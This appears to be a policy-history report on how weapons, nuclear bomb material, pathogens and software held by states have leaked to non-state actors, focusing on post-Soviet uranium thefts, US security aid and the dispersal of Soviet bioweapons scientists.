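# How dangerous capabilities held by states have leaked to non-state actors

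## What counts as a leak, and the steps by which one happens

Governments hold weapons, bomb materials, dangerous pathogens and hacking tools that they mean to keep from everyone else. Some have reached insurgents, criminals, terrorists and private dealers through theft, gifts to allied militias, resale, capture in war and the copying of files. The problem is old. *Arsenals Adrift*, a Small Arms Survey study of how arms escape from lawful stocks, mentions Germanic war bands that carried weapons looted from Roman armouries. The problem now also involves the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which exist as files that companies and governments must guard.

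Arms tracers, nuclear security officials and computer security researchers mostly study leaks separately, and they count them by different rules. Comparing their figures is of little use until those rules are clear.

### Definitions

A leak happens when a capability held by a state, or by somebody else on its behalf, reaches a non-state actor. The capability may be a material, a finished weapon, a pathogen, a skill or a piece of software. A non-state actor is any group, firm or person not acting as a government, from an insurgent army to a lone dealer. *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), a binding decision on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, defines the term in nearly the same way, as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* adds that the Council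 deliberately chose a broader term than "terrorist". The definition depends on whether the person is acting with a state's authority, not on their job, so a police officer who sells rifles out of the station armoury is a non-state actor in that sale.

Arms researchers call leaks "diversion". Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in conflict zones and traces them back to their makers, applies the term in *Typology of Diversion* (2018) to any loss of weapons or ammunition from state control that ends with unauthorised users acquiring them. It acknowledges that governments have never agreed on a definition. *Diversion Analysis Framework*, a paper by Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses a narrower description, in which the rerouting must break national or international law. That condition fits badly here because a government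 that secretly arms a foreign militia may break no law of its own. This report counts such supplies as leaks, just as Conflict Armament Research counts them as diversion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear activity, uses a much broader definition. It defines illicit trafficking, as quoted in Zaitseva's *Nuclear Trafficking* (2010), to include any unauthorised acquisition, supply, possession, use, transfer or disposal of radioactive material, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". An incident can count even if nobody wanted or received the material, so states report accidental losses and chance finds to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, along with failed smuggling attempts and even frauds involving harmless goods. Richard Hoskins, who ran the section responsible for the database, defended this breadth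 in the IAEA Bulletin (2008) on the grounds that a lost source is a sign of weak controls, which a thief might exploit next.

The choice of definition changes the count a great deal. According to *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026), states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and the IAEA judged that 3,147 of them had no connection, or probably none, with trafficking or malicious use. *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Physics Today, 2026) puts the number with a confirmed or likely connection at 359, nearly 8 percent. The reports on the other 1,120 or so held too little information to tell. Counting all 4,626 incidents as nuclear smuggling would therefore overstate the total by a factor of roughly three to thirteen, depending on how many of the unclear cases were smuggling.

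When applied to states' capabilities, "leak" has a meaning closer to the arms tracers' rule. A gauge that disappears from a building site is an IAEA incident but not a leak, because no state held it. Uranium that a worker carries out of a state fuel plant is a leak even if the police arrest the worker before any sale. Accidental losses still matter as evidence of poor custody. In 2009 a radiation alarm at a Dutch scrap dealer's gate detected a piece of metal contaminated with bomb-usable uranium in a load from St Petersburg. Zaitseva found no sign of criminal intent, but the metal had left its facility and its country without anyone noticing.

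### Five routes out of state hands

The five routes differ mainly in who decides that the item should go.

In theft, the person who decides is either an insider, who has authorised access and takes or passes on what they are trusted with, or an outsider, who gets past the guards. The IAEA's draft glossary of nuclear security (2020) applies "insider" more broadly, to anyone whose access would let them do this. According to Small Arms Survey, a 2004 audit in Papua New Guinea estimated that about 30 percent of the police force's small arms had gone to the illicit market. The authorities responded by issuing weapon safes to the smaller stations, but thieves took many of the safes as well. State collapse is grouped with theft because it removes the guards, the payroll and the record-keepers at once.

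In deliberate supply, a government chooses to arm a proxy, an armed group that fights in a state's interest without belonging to its forces. In resale, an authorised recipient passes the arms on to someone else. The recipient is often another government, which does so despite having signed an end-user certificate (a written promise about who will hold the arms). Conflict Armament Research counts both as "state-sponsored diversion", although resale is much more common in its data. In 44 of 236 such cases, the goods went straight from the country of manufacture to the unauthorised user. In the other 192, a state that had imported the goods passed them on.

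Capture and looting need no consent from anyone on the losing side. Copying differs from all the other routes because the owner still has the item afterwards. The arms tracers' typology, which they built for objects, does not include copying.

Investigators often cannot tell which route an item took. Conflict Armament Research identified the point of loss in only 1,072 of 11,093 cases. Of these, battlefield capture accounted for 30 percent, state-sponsored diversion for 22 percent, badly secured stockpiles for 12 percent and state collapse for 5 percent. Another 27 percent were traced no further than a national authority, with no explanation of the loss, and the cause was unclear in the remaining 4 percent. The organisation warns that its investigators work where security and local officials allow, so these shares describe only the weapons they saw.

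### The chain

Having a dangerous thing and doing damage with it are some distance apart. Before a leak can cause harm, six things have to happen:

1. Custody fails, or the holder gives it up.
2. The loss goes unnoticed, or the holder cannot or will not repair it.
3. The item moves.
4. It reaches someone who wants it.
5. That holder can make it work.
6. The holder uses it.

Malaret Baldo and colleagues reconstruct an arms shipment from Nicaragua that met almost no obstacles at any step. Two arms dealers posed as brokers for the Panamanian National Police, with a fake purchase order and end-user certificate, and obtained 3,000 Kalashnikov-pattern rifles. Nicaraguan officials never checked with Panama, and a telephone call might have stopped the leak at this second step. The ship *Otterloo* sailed with papers that gave Panama as its destination but unloaded at the Colombian port of Turbo, probably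 with the help of customs agents. The weapons were for the Autodefensas Unidas de Colombia, a paramilitary force, which had everything it needed to use them because the same cargo included 2.5 million rounds of ammunition.

Nuclear smuggling has usually failed at a later step, when sellers look for a buyer. Hoskins wrote in the IAEA Bulletin that most of the sellers police caught were amateurs with no particular buyer, and that their need to advertise exposed them to undercover officers. He found this only partly reassuring, because an experienced gang would be harder to catch. Zaitseva points out that a competent end user who obtains material has every reason to keep quiet, so the demand side of the trade remains largely guesswork.

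A safeguard can cut any link. Put as arithmetic, the chance that a given item ends in harm is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six steps succeeded half the time, one item in 64 would get through, and halving the probability of any one step would make it one in 128. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the six probabilities. The measures that the UN Security Council demanded of all states in 2004 address the early steps. Accounting affects whether anyone notices a loss, physical protection covers custody, border controls cover movement, and export and end-user controls cover who receives the goods. None of them affects whether the eventual holder can make the item work.

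Some measures are cheap. After soldiers stole an estimated eight rocket launchers from Australian military stocks between 2002 and 2007, the defence forces barred anyone from entering weapons stores unsupervised. The United States keeps munitions storage staff away from the records and does not let record-keepers count stock unless storage staff are present. Small Arms Survey gives both examples. Together, the measures address the first two links, because a thief needs one accomplice to steal the item and another to hide the loss.

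Two things complicate the arithmetic. First, a state owns thousands of items in many places, so there are many chains, and breaking one does not affect the others. Ammunition may be safe in a guarded depot and then go to a police post with a broken lock, which is why Small Arms Survey argues that weak security at one point can undo strong security at another. Second, the timing of detection matters. In the IAEA's account of an attack on a nuclear site, the intruder must finish a series of tasks that each take some minutes, and guards can begin to respond only once they detect the intruder. Barriers the intruder passes before the alarm therefore give the guards no extra time to respond. Similarly, a theft that a weekly inventory would reveal within a week can go unnoticed for months if inventories are yearly.

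Deliberate supply removes the early steps. The government authorizes the transfer, knows about it and often arranges the transport, so its own physical security and inventory records offer no protection. Only the government's reluctance to supply the capability, or obstacles at the later steps, can limit the harm.

### Four kinds of capability

How easily the chain completes depends heavily on what has leaked, and four kinds are worth keeping apart because different things limit their spread.

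Some dangerous capabilities are limited by the amount of scarce material available. A nuclear bomb needs separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, compared with less than 1 percent in natural uranium. Producing either takes a large industrial effort, so a group without a state behind it would have to steal or buy the material. Holders of such material can weigh their stock, which holders of other capabilities cannot do. Material accounting, which means measuring and recording a stock so that a missing amount shows up, can in principle reveal any substantial theft. But Zaitseva reports that managers at several Russian plants in the 1990s learned of missing uranium only after the police had recovered it.

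Age and the need for supplies limit how long a leaked weapon stays usable. MANPADS, or man-portable air-defence systems, are guided missiles such as the American Stinger and the Soviet SA-7 that one or two people can carry and fire from the shoulder at an aircraft. They come complete, so a thief needs training more than parts, but their batteries and other components deteriorate. According to Small Arms Survey, the US Defense Department ranks munitions by how destructive they are and how quickly a thief could use them, and it puts a missile stored with its launcher in the most sensitive class. Rifles barely age, and Conflict Armament Research has documented diverted weapons and ammunition dating back to the 1940s.

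Much of what a weapons laboratory can do rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that its staff gained through practice and that documents do not capture. Such a capability spreads when a scientist emigrates, goes to work for a new employer or trains a successor, and it fades when a team breaks up. Someone who steals only the laboratory's papers may get stuck at the fifth link.

Files have almost no such limits. A zero-day exploit is a tool that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. It keeps working until the maker learns of the flaw and repairs it, and even then it works against machines whose owners have not installed the repair. Copying takes moments and leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing, and the second link fails unless somebody has logged the access. Movement, the third link, takes almost no effort. Recovering one copy does not show whether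 others exist. Nuclear regulators already treat information this way. The IAEA defines sensitive information, software included, by the damage that disclosing, altering or destroying it could do, without reference to quantity. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, are also files of this kind, although running a large model takes computing hardware that an exploit does not need.

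Real cases combine these kinds. A pathogen, for example, is a material, but it can reproduce, so scarcity is only a weak limit. Using one as a weapon still takes know-how.

### Two hard cases

When a private dealer obtains weapons technology from one state's programme and sells it to another state, it counts as a leak even though the final owner is a government, because the technology passed through the hands of someone who acted without lawful authority and could have sold it to anyone. The clearest example is the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea, as van Ham and Bosch (2007) note in *Global Non-Proliferation and Counter-Terrorism*. The Fourth Freedom Forum, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, names the exposure of that network as one reason the Security Council acted against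 non-state actors in 2004. If the dealer's government approved the sales, however, one state has supplied another and there was no leak. Governments deny such approval whether or not they gave it, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a leak occurred.

A firm that builds missiles or hacking tools for a government is not itself a government, but giving it blueprints is not a leak, because it has lawful authority to hold them on the state's behalf. Small Arms Survey similarly counts arms still in the factory as part of the national stockpile if they are destined for the armed forces. A leak happens when the capability leaves the firm without permission, as when a manager at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for governments, sold some of them to a Russian broker.

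A capability is harder to classify as state-held when a firm develops it on its own account and the government is one customer among several. A workable test is whether a state has a legal say, through contract, licence or secrecy rules, over who else may have it. An exploit built to a government's order meets this test. Most commercial AI models would not, or would meet it only in part, where export rules apply. Their theft would follow the same steps, but a company would be guarding them at the first step.

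## Thefts of nuclear bomb material after the Soviet collapse

Soviet plants produced an estimated 1,200 to 1,400 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) between 1949 and 1988, according to Bukharin, a researcher at Princeton University. More than half went into nuclear weapons, which the Ministry of Defence held. Much of the rest fuelled submarines and research reactors and was kept at institutes, factories, shipyards and naval depots. After the Soviet state broke up in December 1991, almost every known theft of bomb material began at one of these sites.

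### How the Soviet system guarded its stock

The Soviet Union protected its nuclear material mainly by controlling the people around it. Its weapons plants were in closed cities, which were fenced, left off public maps, and open to outsiders only by permit. The security police vetted and monitored the staff, and sealed borders kept them in the country. Nuclear jobs paid well and often passed from parent to child. A worker who stole uranium would have had much to lose and nobody to sell it to.

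The navy relied on similar methods. According to *Andreeva Guba*, from the American television documentary series Frontline, the Andreyeva Bay base near Murmansk had a guard watching its alarm system around the clock, and outsiders could not board the boat that served it. The base could repel an attack but had little protection against theft by its own sailors.

The Soviet system relied on trusting and watching its staff, and did little to measure its nuclear material. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995* (Ewell 1998) describes how, before American aid arrived, some sites in the newly independent states (NIS), the former Soviet republics, kept handwritten ledgers and secured their material with a rusty padlock on an old gate. A US official told the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative newsroom, that some facilities had no seals, no badge system and no computerised record of how much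 material they held or where it was.

In 1992 the Russian government freed prices, and wages fell far behind them within months. Some guards went unpaid, the borders opened, and the police state that had watched the workforce broke down. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995), written by an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, describes a review of the plants that found no equipment at the gates to detect nuclear material. When testers at the closed city of Arzamas-16 tried to carry material past the sentries, one in every two or three got through. At Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory, a storekeeper stole 5.5 kg of unenriched uranium along with platinum, titanium and tantalum. Investigators could not tell from the records what was missing because the store had not taken an inventory.

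The allowances for normal losses left even more room for theft. Processing uranium always leaves some behind in the equipment, so a plant writes off a small share. At Mayak, a plant in the Urals that handled tonnes of material, the accepted share ran from 0.08 to 0.85 percent, or 0.8 to 8.5 kg per tonne. A thief could therefore have taken more than 7 kg per tonne while recorded losses stayed within the normal range. However, Mytsykov counted about ten criminal cases in four years and saw no basis for press claims that material was pouring out of Russia.

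### The theft at Luch

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, exploited such an allowance at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Luch allowed for the irretrievable loss of 3 percent of its material. Smirnov weighed HEU, handed it out to research teams and did the accounting for it himself. Between May and September 1992 he repeatedly took 50 to 70 grams of 90 percent HEU while his colleagues were out of the room and carried it home. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts 25 to 30 removals and puts the total at about 1 percent of the institute's material, a third of the permitted loss. Investigators later measured the stolen material at 1,538 grams.

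Smirnov explained the theft in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong. His pay had not kept up with inflation, and he had read a newspaper story about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium. He stopped once he had stolen more than that, which he said took three and a half months, though others report five. He had given little thought to buyers. He planned to drop hints at the offices of trading firms around Moscow and hoped to get about $500, enough for a new refrigerator and a gas stove.

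Police caught Smirnov at Podolsk railway station in October 1992, on his way to Moscow with the uranium. He said they had come for some neighbours standing beside him, who had stolen batteries from their factory. According to a US government case list reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the police suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. In both versions nobody was looking for uranium, and Frontline notes that the institute's records did not show the loss. He faced up to ten years in prison, but the court gave him three years' probation.

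Camp argues that requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material would probably have helped to catch or stop Smirnov. A radiation detector at the door might also have helped. Guards and fences made no difference because he was allowed to be where he was.

Workers at the Elektrostal fuel factory east of Moscow stole material in much the same way. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a metalworker carried out 1.7 kg of 21 percent HEU in a bag of apples in 1994, and that Russia's security service arrested him only in June 1995, after hearing he was looking for a buyer.

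### Break-ins at the naval bases

The thefts near Murmansk were cruder. On the night of 29 July 1993 two sailors at Andreyeva Bay cut an alarm wire, forced a padlock with a metal bar and took two fresh fuel rods for submarine reactors. One of them, Antonov, was the guard on duty at the alarm post. The rods held 1.8 kg of 36 percent HEU. Investigators suspected Antonov at once and recovered the material before it left the area. He and his partner went to prison for four and five years. They said that two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted both officers for lack of proof.

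Four months later, a naval officer stole 4.5 kg of 20 percent HEU from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. His brother, who worked there, had told him the fuel was poorly guarded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. The thieves kept the fuel in a garage for months. The authorities recovered it in June 1994, after one suspect's brother asked a colleague to help find a customer and the colleague reported him. Two men received sentences of three and a half years.

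The sailors who stole naval fuel were easier to catch than Smirnov, who stole powder from Luch, although they had needed far less knowledge of site procedures. Fuel rods can be counted, and the next guard to pass would see a broken padlock. A shortfall in powder can go unnoticed indefinitely if it stays within the loss allowance.

### Munich, Prague and Sukhumi

In the summer of 1994 Justiniano Torres, a Colombian, sold a sample of nuclear material to an undercover German agent. In August he flew from Moscow to Munich on a Lufthansa flight with 363 grams of plutonium in a suitcase, and police were waiting for him. The plutonium in his suitcase made up 98 percent of the total in Zaitseva's list of confirmed cases. Torres was sentenced to almost five years in prison, and two Spanish accomplices to between three and four. The plutonium probably came from the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering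 at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. According to the US case list, Russia had arrested several accomplices by February 1996, including a key figure in the theft, but it never officially confirmed where the material came from.

In December 1994 an anonymous caller led Czech police to a parked car in Prague that contained 2.7 kg of 87.7 percent HEU. A group that included a former Russian nuclear worker had brought it in by train and spent about six months trying to sell it. Analysts linked it to two small finds in the Czech Republic in 1995 and to less than a gram of HEU that undercover German police had obtained in Landshut in June 1994. The Landshut sample came from a stock more than three thousand times its size, which has given investigators good reason to take small seizures seriously.

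Nobody has recovered the HEU missing from the Vekua Institute of Physics and Technology in Sukhumi, the main city of Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in a war that began in 1992. Fighting closed the institute, and when Russian inspectors returned in 1997, they found it abandoned and could not locate material listed in the 1992 inventory. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, put the loss at up to 2 kg of 90 percent HEU, based on interviews with Georgian, Russian and IAEA officials. Zaitseva uses 655 grams, a figure from Valter Kashiya, a senior official of the institute, who said in 2001 that this amount had gone missing and had turned up in Poland. A year later he said that 655 grams was only what his own laboratory had held, and that the whole institute might have had 2 kg or more. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged a recovery, and by 2002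 Georgia had not reported the loss to the IAEA. Kashiya's second account reconciles the two numbers, which makes the higher one more likely, but no outsider has checked his account against the institute's records.

### What the cases add up to

Zaitseva's 2010 review covers 26 cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments confirmed 19 of them to the IAEA, and she judged the other seven credible from open sources. The table lists each case of 100 grams or more.

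| Year | Place | Material | Grams | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed to the IAEA** | | | | |
| 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | HEU, 50% | 150 | Discovery in a bank vault, inside a metal shipment |
| 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | HEU, 90% | 2,972 | Arrest of sellers |
| 1994 | Munich, Germany | Plutonium | 363 | Sting |
| 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | HEU, 87.7% | 2,730 | Anonymous tip |
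| 1995 | Moscow, Russia | HEU, 21% | 1,700 | Sting |
| 2003 | Sadakhlo, Georgia | HEU, 89% | about 170 | Seizure |
| 1994–2009 | 13 smaller incidents | Both | about 165 | Various |
| | **Total, 19 incidents** | | **about 8,250** | |
| **Other credible cases** | | | | |
| 1992 | Podolsk, Russia (Luch) | HEU, 90% | 1,500 | Chance arrest |
| 1993 | Andreyeva Bay, Russia | HEU, 36% | 1,800 | Suspicion of the guard |
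| 1993 | Sevmorput, Russia | HEU, 20% | 4,500 | Colleague's report |
| 1996 | Tomsk, Russia | HEU, 90% | 145 | Missing from stock |
| 1992–1997 | Sukhumi, Georgia | HEU, 90% | 655 | Missing from stock |
| 1998 | Chelyabinsk region, Russia | HEU, level unknown | 18,500 | Foiled attempt |
| 2000 | Elektrostal, Russia | HEU, 21% | 3,700 | Arrest of a seller |
| | **Total, 7 cases** | | **30,800** | |

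A few events make up most of both totals. Incidents in St Petersburg, Prague and Moscow account for nine-tenths of the confirmed weight. The Chelyabinsk attempt, in which the employees never got the material out, accounts for 60 percent of the second group's total. Three of the 19 confirmed incidents happened at sites in the United States, Japan and Germany and so have no link to the Soviet collapse, but together they involved less than 4 grams.

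Potter and Sokova doubt two of the largest entries, St Petersburg and Chelyabinsk, and found no reports of a trial or conviction in either case. The regional security service chief announced the Chelyabinsk plot two days before Russia's annual secret services holiday, which led some Russian researchers to suspect that the service had made it up to impress Moscow. Atomic energy ministry officials at first denied the incident in private, but a senior official later confirmed it in print. The evidence for St Petersburg is somewhat better. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* named the accused factory worker, Shevelyov, and reported that he had sent his son to the city to find a buyer. Without these two cases, the combined total falls from about 39 kg to under 18 kg.

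Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) write in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that none of the seizures was large enough for a nuclear explosion, though they think the Chelyabinsk material might have come close, depending on its enrichment. They still take the seizures seriously because each one proves that custody failed. Until investigators know who took the material and how, nobody can be sure that the security gap has closed.

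### Sellers without buyers

Potter and Sokova found that in most of the early cases, the thief was an employee acting alone out of economic desperation. Some of the middlemen were swindlers. In December 2001 police near Moscow arrested members of the Balashikha crime group who were offering a kilogram of "weapons-grade" uranium, which turned out to be reactor fuel with 2.4 percent U-235. *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001), by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, lists 13 confirmed cases. Police recovered the material after it had left the former Soviet Union in five cases and before it left in seven. The material in the remaining case, the Sukhumi uranium, was never found.

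Zaitseva found no recorded case with an obvious link to a government or terrorist group that wanted a bomb. The buyers were usually police. She plotted the cases motivated by profit alongside those that police or intelligence agencies broke up, and the two curves were almost identical. This is partly because a successful sale would stay hidden.

Police stings also raise the question of whether they were creating the trade. Russian officials accused Western agents of inventing a market, and after the Munich case the German parliament investigated the country's foreign intelligence service for letting plutonium travel on a passenger plane. Germany banned nuclear stings soon afterwards, and the number carried out each year has since fallen by about half. Munich is the most troubling example because undercover agents bought a sample before the main delivery. Zaitseva nevertheless found that most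 stings responded to a tip that somebody was already selling, and that very few involved agents asking plant workers to steal. Smirnov had no buyer in mind when he stole, and the Sevmorput thieves started looking for one only after the theft. Undercover buyers may have drawn some material across borders, but they do not explain why it was stolen from the plants.

There are a few signs of real demand. In 2003 a visitor from St Petersburg asked workers at a chemical plant in Kirovo-Chepetsk for 15 kg of uranium and agreed to pay about $3,000. They took it out for him, and police learned of the deal only because a local businessman invited to the negotiations reported it. In the most serious case, in June 2011, Moldovan police arrested a lawyer, Teodor Chetrus, who was delivering a few grams of HEU to a man working with them. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a potential buyer from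 Sudan was in the Moldovan capital at the time, and Bunn and colleagues describe him as a real buyer. Neither source names him. The alleged organiser, a retired Russian colonel who remains at large, wanted about $36 million for a kilogram, whereas Smirnov had hoped to get $500 for 1.5 kg.

### Better security and less material to steal

The United States responded with the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1992 and was named after the two senators who sponsored it. Its nuclear security work mainly involved helping former Soviet sites protect and count their material, and removing material from places that could not be made safe.

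The US Energy Department's programme for protecting and accounting for nuclear material paid for fences, cameras, vaults, exit detectors and computerised accounts. According to Ewell, its budget rose from $11 million in 1994 to $137 million in 1998, when it covered 53 sites in eight countries. Luch and Obninsk were among the sites that received extensive upgrades. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that only 113 of the 332 buildings that needed new security systems had them by that February. By 2007 the department had spent about $1.3 billion on upgrades in Russia and other countries, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) warned that the department's count of secured buildings might be misleading. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity in 2015 that Washington had spent about $4 billion over 25 years helping Russia tighten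 control of its bomb-usable material.

Removing HEU from a site is a more permanent way to protect it, because none is left there to guard. The best-known operation was Project Sapphire. In November 1994, with the Kazakh government's agreement, American aircraft flew about 600 kg of HEU from the Ulba Metallurgy Plant in Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. That is more than fifteen times the combined weight of every case in the table. Ewell reports that in December 1996 a court sentenced 18 people over the theft of 146 kg of low-enriched uranium, which is not bomb material, and 439 kg of thorium from the same plant. The group had recruited mid-level employees and sold the metals to a Russian businessman, who had a former customs officer helping with shipping.

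The United States and Russia also returned Soviet-supplied HEU to Russia from research reactors in other countries, and worked to convert reactors to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. Under a separate purchase agreement, Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons stocks into power-station fuel by 2013, more than a third of all the HEU that Soviet plants had made.

Security equipment helps only if people maintain it and follow the procedures. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth, 2015) reports cases in which American-supplied equipment fell into disrepair, and says that in 2006 staff at several sites doubted they could maintain it without American support. Russian regulations also did not require plants to look for thefts of small amounts over a long period, which was Smirnov's method. By then Russia had detectors at the doors, which would have made it harder for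 him to get the material out, but the accounting might still have missed the theft.

### Why recorded thefts fell

Zaitseva runs a database at the University of Salzburg that includes both government-confirmed cases and press reports. It lists 29 thefts of fissile material, including low-enriched uranium, from 1991 to 1999 and eight from 2000 to 2009. The decline was sharper for highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because she found no thefts of either in Russia after the first half of the 1990s. She attributes the decline mainly to better security, along with improved economies.

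The timing only partly fits that explanation. The known thefts of HEU stopped around 1995, but five years later two-thirds of the buildings that needed new systems still lacked them. The early upgrades covered some of the sites where material had already been stolen, so they may have done more good than the building count suggests. The upgrades better explain why thefts stayed rare than why they first became rare.

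Economic recovery probably accounts for some of the difference. Smirnov said he would never have stolen if the economy had been in order. Attempts to sell radioactive material for profit were also rarer in the richer United States, where Zaitseva recorded two from 2000 to 2009, compared with 41 in Russia, out of similar numbers of seizures and detections. But in August 1998 the Russian government defaulted, the rouble collapsed and pay again lost much of its value. No known HEU theft dates from that slump, and the only possible case is the disputed Chelyabinsk attempt. By then something other than wages was holding thefts down, whether better locks or stronger policing.

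Some of the fall must come from weaker detection and reporting. Ewell noted in 1998 that intelligence services had become wary after Munich, and that some agents had turned away material to avoid getting involved. By a rough calculation, if thefts had continued at the pace of the 1990s while the chance of discovering them halved along with the number of stings, Zaitseva's database would list about 16 for the next decade. It lists eight, so weaker detection could explain a good part of the drop but not all of it. Russian official figures do not settle how many thefts took place. In 1999 the atomic energy ministry's head of material accounting spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material, and a year later a deputy minister spoke of at least 23 attempts in ten years. Potter and Sokova also report that Russia's nuclear regulator withdrew its annual reports, which listed accounting failures, from public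 view.

Most of the bomb material seized after 2000 appears to be old material that sellers were still trying to sell, rather than evidence of continuing thefts. Georgia intercepted 89 percent HEU in 2003, 2006 and 2010, and Moldova's case followed in 2011. US and French laboratories matched the Moldovan sample to others seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. All three came in similar containers, and officials believe they originated at Mayak. In each case the sellers claimed to have more, up to 30 kg in Paris, but nobody has proved this. American scientists dated the production of the Bulgarian sample to within a month of 30 October 1993. It could have been stolen at any time between its production and its seizure in 1999, although US intelligence officials think the stock has been outside government control since the mid-1990s.

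On balance, the fall in thefts of bomb material looks real. Security and pay improved during the same years, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. Even so, in 2011 the CIA still judged it highly unlikely that Russia had recovered all of the material already stolen.

### Cooperation after 2014

Roth traces the breakdown between Washington and Moscow to disputes that predated the war in Ukraine. American officials insisted on visiting sites before, during and after upgrades to check that the money was spent as intended. Russia's security service saw the visits as a chance for Americans to spy, and Russian officials resented being treated as recipients of aid. When the original Nunn-Lugar agreement expired in 2013, Russia refused to renew it, and the replacement left out the Ministry of Defence and its warhead stores. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United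 States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy, which Moscow valued, and that December Russia ended most of the security work that Washington wanted to continue.

The United States left upgrades unfinished at eight sites belonging to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). The US Energy Department said Russia would pay for the planned work itself. Some joint projects continued, including the return of highly enriched uranium from third countries. In October 2016, Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and ended joint work on converting its research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found that the programme had upgraded dozens of Russian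 sites but had not completed all its planned work.

American experts have therefore seen little of Russia's main nuclear sites firsthand for more than a decade, and outsiders cannot say how well the fences, detectors and ledgers have held up. Washington has shifted some of its effort to Ukraine. GAO reported in 2025 that Congress had given the US nuclear security agency an extra $161.3 million to respond to the war there. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 also ended foreign funding at Andreyeva Bay, where the two sailors had broken into the fuel store in 1993. The site still holds spent fuel from Soviet submarines, which is much harder to steal than the fresh rods the sailors took. The Moscow Times' *How This Russian Nuclear Waste Dump Became an Unlikely Victim* (2026) reports that Russia now manages the clean-up alone and that the work keeps falling behind schedule.

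## Soviet biological weapons expertise, pathogen collections and laboratory insiders

The Soviet collapse left uranium behind rusty padlocks and emptied the laboratories where the country had developed biological weapons, which spread disease among people, livestock or crops. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that the party leadership had approved a massive expansion of the country's programme only months earlier. The Soviet Union then ran the programme in secret for two decades.

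### The programme and its collapse

Much of the expanded programme belonged to Biopreparat, founded in 1973. It looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation, but the Ministry of Defence funded it and a lieutenant general ran it (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999, *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*). Its two main research centres were Vector, in Siberia, which worked on viruses, and an institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, which worked on bacteria. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to mass-produce anthrax if total war came, but never ran at full capacity. Outside Biopreparat, the military had its own laboratories, and the agriculture ministry ran institutes that worked on crop and livestock diseases. The anti-plague system, a public health network dating from tsarist times, supplied the military with samples and research.

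Estimates of the programme's workforce vary with who is counted. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, put it at about 70,000. The US National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007) gives 30,000 to 40,000 specialists. Far fewer people had knowledge a weapons buyer would want. Biopreparat had some 9,000 scientists and engineers, and Bozheyeva and colleagues cite Western estimates that as many as 2,000 of them were experts on deadly pathogens.

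In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme closed, and its funding stopped. Vector lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994. Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. Those who stayed earned about $100 a month and sometimes went unpaid. These figures come from *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology. According to the article, Western governments most feared that foreign governments or terrorists might hire the scientists, that somebody might smuggle out the pathogens, and that the institutes might sell their equipment.

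### Where the scientists went

Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated in the late 1990s that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of building biological weapons. Stepnogorsk lost 500 of its 700 biotechnologists after 1992, but Bozheyeva and colleagues found that most joined commercial firms or moved to Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and other former Soviet states.

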